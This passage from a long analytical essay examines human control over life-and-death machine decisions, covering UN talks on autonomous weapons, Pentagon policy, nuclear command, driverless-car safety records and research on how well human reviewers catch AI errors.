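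On this account, an officer may lack meaningful control despite approving every strike, while a weapon that acts alone may still be under such control. But an army would struggle to show that its drone responds to every reason that might matter in a battle, because nobody can list them all in advance. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper from the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag) for one of its members, gives more practical criteria, including whether people understand the system, can predict and monitor it, and can intervene effectively.

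In the Geneva talks, some states argued that the law requires "meaningful" control, while others said that the human involvement needed depends on the situation. The chair proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise, and most states endorsed it in 2025. Some campaigners saw this as a loss. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September 2026 session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

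### The UN draft of December 2025

The expert group worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combined bans on some systems and uses with limits on the rest. It contained four bans:

- using systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise can't comply with international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought
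- using a system if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires
- attacking civilians or civilian objects with an autonomous weapon
- making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that can't comply with the law, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures

Most of this repeats rules that already apply to every weapon. The ban on effects that people can't anticipate matters most here, because software that learns from data can behave in ways its makers didn't expect.

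For systems that remain legal, the draft called for context-appropriate human judgement and control and listed ways to achieve it. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. So the captain might restrict her drone to tanks inside the valley, for two hours and at most three attacks. The drone must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, even by learning during flight, and there must be a way to deactivate it in time or make it destroy itself. A human must also assess the legal obligations.

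None of this requires the captain to approve each attack. She controls the drone by setting its limits, and its software determines which tanks it destroys and when within those limits. The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter in this respect, because it requires a human decision before an app suspends a driver's account.

The draft also gave no figures for any of the limits. A two-hour mission over an empty desert is very different from a two-month mission over a city, and the term "context-appropriate" leaves each army to judge what is acceptable.

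### What the states cut in September 2026

The group adopted its final report at a session formally held on 4 September that ended early the next day. The adopted report omitted several provisions from earlier drafts.

| Provision in earlier drafts | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Ban on making or transferring unlawful systems | The chair removed it on 3 September |
| Use against military objects only | Gone before the final session |
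| Regard for ethical considerations | Cut in the final session |
| Rules that also apply to design and development | Cut in the final session |
| Compliance with international law in general | Narrowed to humanitarian law in the final session |
| Systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Cut in the final session |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies | Cut in the final session |

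Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The newspaper relied on documents and three people who knew about the discussions, and neither government answered its questions. Austria later told a meeting that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

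Washington and Moscow weren't responsible for every cut. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, records the chair's explanation of the first cut. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but a weaker "should" might have undermined duties that states already have. So he dropped the paragraph and left the matter for future negotiations.

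He also acknowledged that some delegations objected to "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" because these weren't agreed terms in humanitarian law and states understood them differently. The objection is reasonable for "explainable", which could mean anything from a log file to a full account of the software's reasoning. It is less convincing for "predictable", because the captain can't choose sensible limits for her drone if she doesn't know how it will behave within them.

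Word order may matter too. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". But the American and Turkish delegates used the phrase "control and human judgment" when they described the agreed text. A government could argue that this phrase lets software exercise the control, as long as a person exercised judgment at some point. Türkiye said for the record that the words set no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control.

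The report still calls for control and human judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply with humanitarian law. It isn't binding.

### Two more years of talks

The states then had to decide at a review conference in November whether to turn the report into a treaty. A United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September records several of their positions.

Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and that more discussion without negotiation would solve nothing. It wanted to negotiate a new, binding protocol to the convention. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria and Pakistan argue that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment.

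The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps war victims and promotes humanitarian law, agrees with them and wants to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could reliably spare civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. This would rule out attacking a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning, which is a lawful target then but may be full of commuters by the time a weapon finds it.

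The United States praised the September report and asked for several more years to work out how existing rules apply. It also wanted states to share information voluntarily about how they follow those rules. The United States prefers guidelines to a treaty because it considers humanitarian law sufficient, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. It sees human judgment and control as useful ways to comply with the law, but not as legal requirements in themselves.

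Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It called human control important for complying with the law, but said each state should decide what form that control takes. Austria also says it supports human control. The main difference between them is that Russia would let each state define the rule for itself, which would do little to restrain any state.

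Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, proposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for an organisation that supports a treaty, describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference had been removed.

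ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November states agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement but admitted that others might take a more pessimistic view.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But the new mandate mentions only an "instrument", which could turn out to be a set of guidelines rather than a convention.

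Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions, without waiting for every military power to agree. Such a treaty could be much stricter, but it wouldn't bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post published 12 days after the conference, continues the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

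### American policy and missile defence

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a human must approve every attack. The American government has explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment can consist of deciding when and where to activate a weapon.

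The directive also requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. They consider, among other things, whether the system works as expected in realistic conditions and whether it can stop or ask for human input if it can't complete its task within set limits. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

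**Missile defence is largely exempt from the senior review.** The exemption covers systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The Phalanx gun on many warships, for example, can detect an incoming missile, assess whether it is a threat and shoot at it without waiting for a person to approve. If it opens fire when the missile is two kilometres away and flying at 300 metres a second, less than seven seconds remain before impact.

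The Pentagon relaxes its procedures for missile defence because there is so little time to act, whereas the FDA regulates urgent medical advice more strictly because a doctor doesn't have time to check it properly. Both positions can be sensible. A sailor who stops to check the target before the gun fires may die with the rest of the crew, while a mistaken shot usually destroys only a missile. The risk grows if the system can mistake an airliner for a missile, so the relaxed procedures are easiest to defend for short-range weapons.

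The ICRC's proposal would also allow most missile defence, since missiles are military by nature. The Pentagon and the ICRC therefore roughly agree about autonomous weapons that target missiles, but they disagree about those that target people, which the ICRC would ban and the Pentagon's directive would subject to a senior review.

The directive may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that in June President Trump ordered an update in a memorandum to speed up the military's use of AI. The Pentagon had 90 days to complete it, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. That period ended in early September, but the government hadn't published a new version by the end of the month. Citing the Washington Post, Xinhua also reported that several provisions in the 2023 directive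 resemble those that American diplomats helped delete in Geneva. The diplomats may have wanted to avoid an international commitment that the new directive would contradict, but neither the State Department nor the Pentagon has confirmed this.

### Nuclear weapons

States come closest to agreement on nuclear launch. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in November 2024. Their statement was short and not legally binding. Few people would have argued against the principle, but agreeing on it still took diplomatic effort because China is wary of American proposals to reduce nuclear risks.

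In 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has resisted similar language in international forums. Later that year, well over a hundred states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia opposed it. Both also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, although the United States had supported a similar one in 2024. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that the broader resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance. The votes show that agreement on the principle of human control hasn't led to agreement on rules, not that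 either country wants a machine to launch its missiles.

The principle also doesn't require a human to assess warnings of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to assess the warning and pass it on. A state could replace him with software and still truthfully say that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons, though that human would have only minutes to act on the software's report.

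### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument from responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He considered three candidates for blame if an autonomous weapon killed people who had surrendered. Blaming the programmer may be unfair, because the programmer may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, or the weapon may have learned behaviour that no programmer could predict. The commander ordered the mission but didn't choose the victims, and blaming her becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the choices. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

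The UN draft says that responsibility can't pass to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability. This settles who will be held legally accountable, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's question of whether blaming that person would be fair.

In many cases it would be fair to blame the commander. A captain who knows that her drone confuses tractors with tanks and sends it over farmland anyway is reckless, so there is no responsibility gap. The hard case is when everyone took reasonable care and the drone did something nobody could have foreseen. Wars between humans also include accidents for which no individual is guilty, and a state may owe compensation even then. Sparrow's gap is therefore probably narrower than he thought, but it widens as weapons become less predictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would narrow it again, because an army couldn't use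 a weapon that nobody properly understands.

### The dignity objection and Arkin's reply

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised a different objection in a 2013 report that called for a halt to the development of these weapons. He argued that a decision to kill should come from a person who can deliberate about it, and that machines have neither morality nor mortality. In later work, he wrote that a machine reduces the people it targets to objects, because nobody considers whether a particular person has to die and the victim can't appeal to anyone's humanity.

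Heyns's objection would apply even to a machine that never broke the law, as would the argument that only someone who could stand trial should judge others. Critics can reply that a soldier killed by artillery fired from ten kilometres away has no chance to appeal to anyone either. Somebody decided to fire at that place and time, but the gunner may have known nothing about the people there. The objection is therefore strongest against a weapon that roams for days and picks out individuals, and weaker against one that an officer launches at a target she has just seen.

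The dignity objection also leads to a stricter rule than the one the ICRC proposes, which would still let the captain's drone attack a tank with people inside without anyone deciding on that attack. The proposal makes more sense as a way to protect civilians and surrendering soldiers, which is how the ICRC's working paper mainly defends it.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and because it doesn't need to defend itself, it can hold fire until its target is confirmed. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break its programmed rules. He also pointed to a 2006 American military survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines serving in Iraq agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

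The poor conduct of human soldiers in some wars doesn't show that robots would do better. Some rules are easy to program, such as a ban on firing inside a marked area around a hospital, but others require judgment. For example, commanders must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no agreed formula for that comparison. Arkin himself supported a moratorium until machines could do better than humans.

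If autonomous weapons ever kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, deciding whether to use them will be harder than either side usually admits. Anyone who accepts Heyns's objection would have to reject them despite the civilian lives saved, while anyone who follows Arkin would have to accept that some people die without any human having decided on their deaths. Russia's claim that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war relies on Arkin's reasoning, but there is no evidence yet that they would.

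### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by IANS, the military also used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

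Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a June interview in The Next Web that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, the company's model had played in this strike.

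If a human did approve the strike, it was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, and a treaty covering only such weapons wouldn't have applied. The deleted provision on human review of AI-identified targets is more relevant, but an army could satisfy it by having an officer approve each target. With human approval, though, investigators could question the person who made the decision, so Sparrow's gap wouldn't arise in its simplest form.

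Even if the officer approved the target, that wouldn't show they had a real chance to notice the mistake. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That average exaggerates the haste, because many people work in parallel and planners prepare some targets long before a war, and it doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. If the records were out of date, even a careful officer who checked the target against them would have confirmed it. To save the school, somebody needed newer information, such as a recent satellite image, and the authority to remove the target from the list.

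The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders still can't tell who approved the strike, what that person saw, or whether better software or a slower process would have prevented it.

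## Which life-and-death decisions are already left to machines?

Since 1980, doctors have implanted defibrillators that decide by themselves whether to shock the heart in patients at high risk of ventricular fibrillation. In this condition, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the person usually passes out within seconds and can die within minutes. That leaves less time for a human check than an officer has when approving targets. Hardly anyone demands that a human approve the shock, so high stakes alone don't keep a decision under human control.

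### When to shock a heart

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest and typically measures the time between heartbeats through a wire in the heart. A cardiologist sets its limits in advance. On one common setting, it treats the rhythm as dangerous if 30 of the last 40 beats came faster than about 190 a minute. For somewhat slower rhythms, it also checks whether the pattern suggests a less dangerous cause, such as exercise. It may try a short burst of rapid pacing, which can end some dangerous rhythms painlessly. Otherwise it charges for several seconds, usually checks that the rhythm hasn't corrected itself, and delivers a shock.

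Patients can't refuse a shock from an implanted defibrillator at the moment it fires, but they agreed to the implant and can ask a doctor to switch the shocks off, as some do near the end of life. The device sometimes shocks a harmless rhythm, which is painful and frightening. MADIT-RIT, a 2012 trial with 1,500 patients, compared different settings. When the device waited for a rate of at least 200 beats a minute, far fewer patients received unnecessary treatment than with conventional settings, and fewer died. Doctors therefore still make an important decision when they choose the settings before an emergency.

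### Collisions in the air and with the ground

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. If a collision is possible within roughly 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate to give the crews opposite instructions.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, while the cargo crew descended as TCAS had instructed. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules at the time were not clear enough about which instruction took priority. They now require pilots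 to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

The rule makes sense because a controller's radar picture is a few seconds old and the controller may not know which TCAS instructions each crew has received. On most aircraft the pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves, but the rules leave them very little freedom to disagree with TCAS, whereas people using ordinary decision support are free to disagree with it.

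Some fighter jets can take control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Pilots can pass out in tight turns because blood drains from the brain, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. Since 2014, the American F-16 has had an automatic system that compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Its designers designed it to act only at the last moment so that it wouldn't interfere with deliberate low flying, and a conscious pilot can override it. In 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona.

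### From a driver to a driving system

These machines take over for seconds, but a driverless car makes every driving decision on a journey. Until recently, road law assumed that a person would make those decisions. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, as does an older convention from 1949, to which the United States belongs.

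Governments relaxed the 1968 rule in steps. An amendment in force since 2016 accepted automated systems that a driver could override or switch off. UN vehicle rules then allowed software to drive a car within its lane on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour. A person still had to be ready to respond to a takeover request, according to Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles*.

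Article 34 bis made the larger change. It entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch treaty record, Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021). In the text published by the UK government (2021), the requirement for a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national rules. So the treaty still requires a driver, but lets each country accept software as one. The government's explanatory memorandum called this a clarification, because the government thought both conventions already allowed automated vehicles. Nobody amended the 1949 convention, and American states have passed their own laws on driverless cars.

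Common technical rules came last, when a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes their core as a safety case, in which the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

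### Remote staff and liability

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest American robotaxi service. Its cars can contact a remote employee when they meet something confusing, such as a blocked street. The employee answers questions or suggests a route, but the car's software keeps driving and decides how to use the advice. This reverses ordinary decision support, in which a machine advises the person who decides. A remote employee can help a car that has stopped, but if a child runs into the road, the car has to react before anyone could assess the scene.

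Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to calling this autonomous driving. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), he calls it "highly automated", with many people behind the scenes. Waymo responds to such doubts by saying that an outside audit found its cars autonomous by industry standards. Both can be right, since a car may make every urgent decision alone and still need human help when it gets stuck. Since 2021, German law has required each driverless vehicle to have a human "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off remotely.

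American authorities responded differently to two crashes involving self-driving cars. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but didn't charge Uber. In 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. There was no driver to prosecute, but California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company paid penalties for failing to report fully what had happened.

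Legislators have started to decide in advance who is responsible when a self-driving car makes a mistake. In Britain, the insurer pays someone injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A 2024 law, not yet fully in force, also makes an authorised company responsible for how the car drives and protects the person in the seat from prosecution for it. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Injured people therefore usually have someone to claim against, even if no individual made the mistake.

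### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, regardless of who was at fault. The figure for human drivers comes from police records. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The correction for unreported crashes is reasonable but uncertain. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%.

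The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, checked the record using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

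| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Police-reportable crashes | Not among the main results | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Too few to compare |

The close match on injuries is partly luck, because the IIHS figure is based on only 14 crashes. The researchers also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, since companies aren't required to publish theirs. But they still found a large advantage using a different method, so Waymo's choice of method is unlikely to have produced the result.

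The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and use different comparisons. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's adjustment gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars work.

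Human drivers cause some of the crashes that remain. About half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. In the two-vehicle collisions of this kind that Teoh and colleagues counted, another driver hit the Waymo from behind 13 times, and the Waymo hit the car ahead twice.

Empty cars explain part of the advantage. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo, so fewer people could get hurt. That can't explain all of it, because Waymo's reduction in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle is also 82%, and airbags don't depend on whether the Waymo has passengers. The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Researchers at Hunter College compared Waymo with New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers, a higher standard, but have retracted their finding that Waymo had 1.5 times those drivers'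 rate of serious crashes. They retracted it because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* A comparison with sober, professional drivers would still be valuable.

Nobody can yet say with confidence how many deaths Waymo's cars prevent. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so one or two more or fewer would change the result considerably. For this reason, Waymo doesn't report deaths separately.

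### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

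Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and a nationwide pause. Sataua reports that Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. After the November ban, Waymo again paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. The company says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

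The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it isn't evidence against the ban. Waymo has carried passengers on freeways in California only since November 2025 and doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison. The regulator also didn't have to wait for an injury. Three cars made the same mistake at the same place, and a fault in shared software can put road workers at risk wherever the cars operate, while a careless human driver endangers one site at a time.

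The state hasn't brought back the requirement for a human driver on city streets, where Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week. It still lets the software make the decisions it has been shown to handle, but no longer the others. Reimer adds that past miles are an imperfect guide because the software keeps changing.

### Public trust and the lift operator

Public trust in driverless cars has grown much less than the technology has advanced. In October 2025, Gallup found that 19% of Americans would own or lease a driverless car if the technology became widely available, the same as in 2018. The share who expected such cars to be common within five years rose 12 points to 31%. New-car buyers are more open to the technology. Ipsos' *How autonomous ride-hailing can steer us toward the future of cars* (2023) shows the share who would consider full autonomy rising from 28% in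 2021 to 36% in 2023.

Attitudes toward self-driving cars differ more between countries than they have changed over time in the United States. VanNieuwkuyk's *Your Next Car Might Drive Better Than You* describes a 2026 survey in which 66% of people in Thailand considered the cars safe, compared with 18% in France and 36% worldwide. Many passengers have accepted them anyway, since paying for a ride takes less commitment than buying a car.

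Lifts also went from human to automatic control. In large buildings, an operator used to close the doors, control the speed and stop the car level with the floor. In the 1850s, Elisha Otis demonstrated a brake that catches a falling lift, and engineers later added locks that stop a lift from moving while its doors are open. By the early twentieth century, residents of some apartment houses were using push-button lifts without an operator.

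Office buildings kept their lift operators for decades longer, partly because coordinating many lifts was difficult and partly because passengers were uneasy about riding without an operator. Owners had a strong reason to replace operators, who had to be paid and could strike. In September 1945, thousands of New York lift operators and other building workers went on strike and stopped much of the city's business. Otis's company installed a fully automatic system in a Dallas office building in 1950, and manufacturers reassured passengers with emergency telephones and stop buttons. Most operators' jobs disappeared over the next two decades.

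So the safety devices came first, large buildings then made the change to save money, and general acceptance came last. People seem to have accepted the change more because they got used to it than because of any published comparison of accident rates. Robotaxis may follow the same path. But a lift runs in a closed shaft and carries only people who chose to get in, whereas a robotaxi also endangers pedestrians, so regulators have more reason to ask for evidence before the public gets used to robotaxis.

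### What the accepted cases share

Four features recur in these cases: a human has no time to act, everyone can measure the outcome, people set the rule beforehand, and the machine doesn't judge anyone's merit or guilt. Few cases have all four.

| Case | No time for a human | Measurable outcome | Rule set beforehand | No judgement of merit or guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
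| TCAS | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fighter jet ground avoidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless car | Only in emergencies | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths | Partly | Yes |
| Lift | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lack of time helps to explain why some decisions are left to machines in defibrillators, fighter jets and ship-borne missile defence. But machines also take over where people have time to decide. Lift operators had plenty of time, as do the eye specialists whom screening software replaces, and a person could drive every robotaxi journey. In these cases, people accepted machines for cheaper or more widely available service, once the machines seemed safe enough.

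The driverless car is also the weakest example of a machine following a rule that people set beforehand. A cardiologist can name the heart rate at which a defibrillator delivers a shock, but much of a modern car's behaviour comes from training on data, and no engineer wrote down what it should do at every junction. The new UN regulations partly make up for this by requiring a safety case, in which the manufacturer provides evidence of how the whole system performs.

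In all five cases, the machine doesn't judge people, though a car could in theory have to choose between hitting one person and hitting another. Bigman and Gray's participants strongly preferred that a human make driving decisions that may kill people. Under Germany's 2021 law, if a driverless car can't avoid endangering someone's life, its software may not weigh one person against another by personal characteristics, such as age or sex.

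## Does a human in the loop do what the rules expect?

Although an implanted defibrillator delivers its shock without human approval, most rules on credit, welfare, hiring and health insurance keep a person involved in the process. That person is supposed to do up to four jobs: catch the machine's errors, correct its bias, hear the people it affects, and answer for the result. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers are expected to notice errors and bias. A right to human review is meant to give people a hearing, and a doctor's signature makes the doctor answerable. Someone can do one of these jobs well and another very badly.

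### Catching errors

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistakes but can also overrule its correct decisions. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. If a reviewer checks them all, fixes 40% of the mistakes (20) and wrongly reverses 3% of the 950 correct decisions (about 29), the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to about 59.

errors after review = (50 × 0.60) + (950 × 0.03) = 30 + 28.5 = 58.5

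The reviewer leaves 97% of the correct decisions alone, yet the number of errors rises from 50 to 58.5. The machine makes 19 correct decisions for every error, so review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to fix an error as to overturn a correct decision. The table shows what happens if one thing changes.

| Change to the example | Errors before review | Errors after review |
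|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 58.5 |
| The reviewer wrongly reverses only 1% | 50 | 39.5 |
| The reviewer fixes 70% of the mistakes | 50 | 43.5 |
| The machine gets 100 cases wrong | 100 | 87 |
| The machine gets 10 cases wrong | 10 | 35.7 |
| The reviewer sees only 200 doubtful cases, which include 40 of the mistakes | 50 | 38.8 |

The same reviewer who improves a poor machine's results makes a very good machine's results worse. The count also gives a missed tumour the same weight as a false alarm. If the reviewer finds 20 missed tumours and sends 28 or 29 healthy people for another scan, most patients would want the review.

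Experiments suggest that such losses are common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

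A hospital will therefore usually gain accuracy by giving its doctors an AI adviser but may lose it by putting them in charge of checking an AI that outperforms them, though it can describe both arrangements as having a human in the loop.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task, people or the AI. When people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI's help, still fewer than the AI alone. They classified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore advice.

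The results varied widely, and many participants were students or online workers. A loan officer with ten years' experience might do better, but experience doesn't remove automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

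### Stronger models

The 2024 analysis covered experiments published before July 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, using 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual results may be wrong. Even so, the two analyses found the same pattern in sets of studies that hardly overlap. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the shortfall has grown.

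Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians on 736 question-and-answer decisions. Each physician answered, saw the AI's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, an apparent success for the human in the loop.

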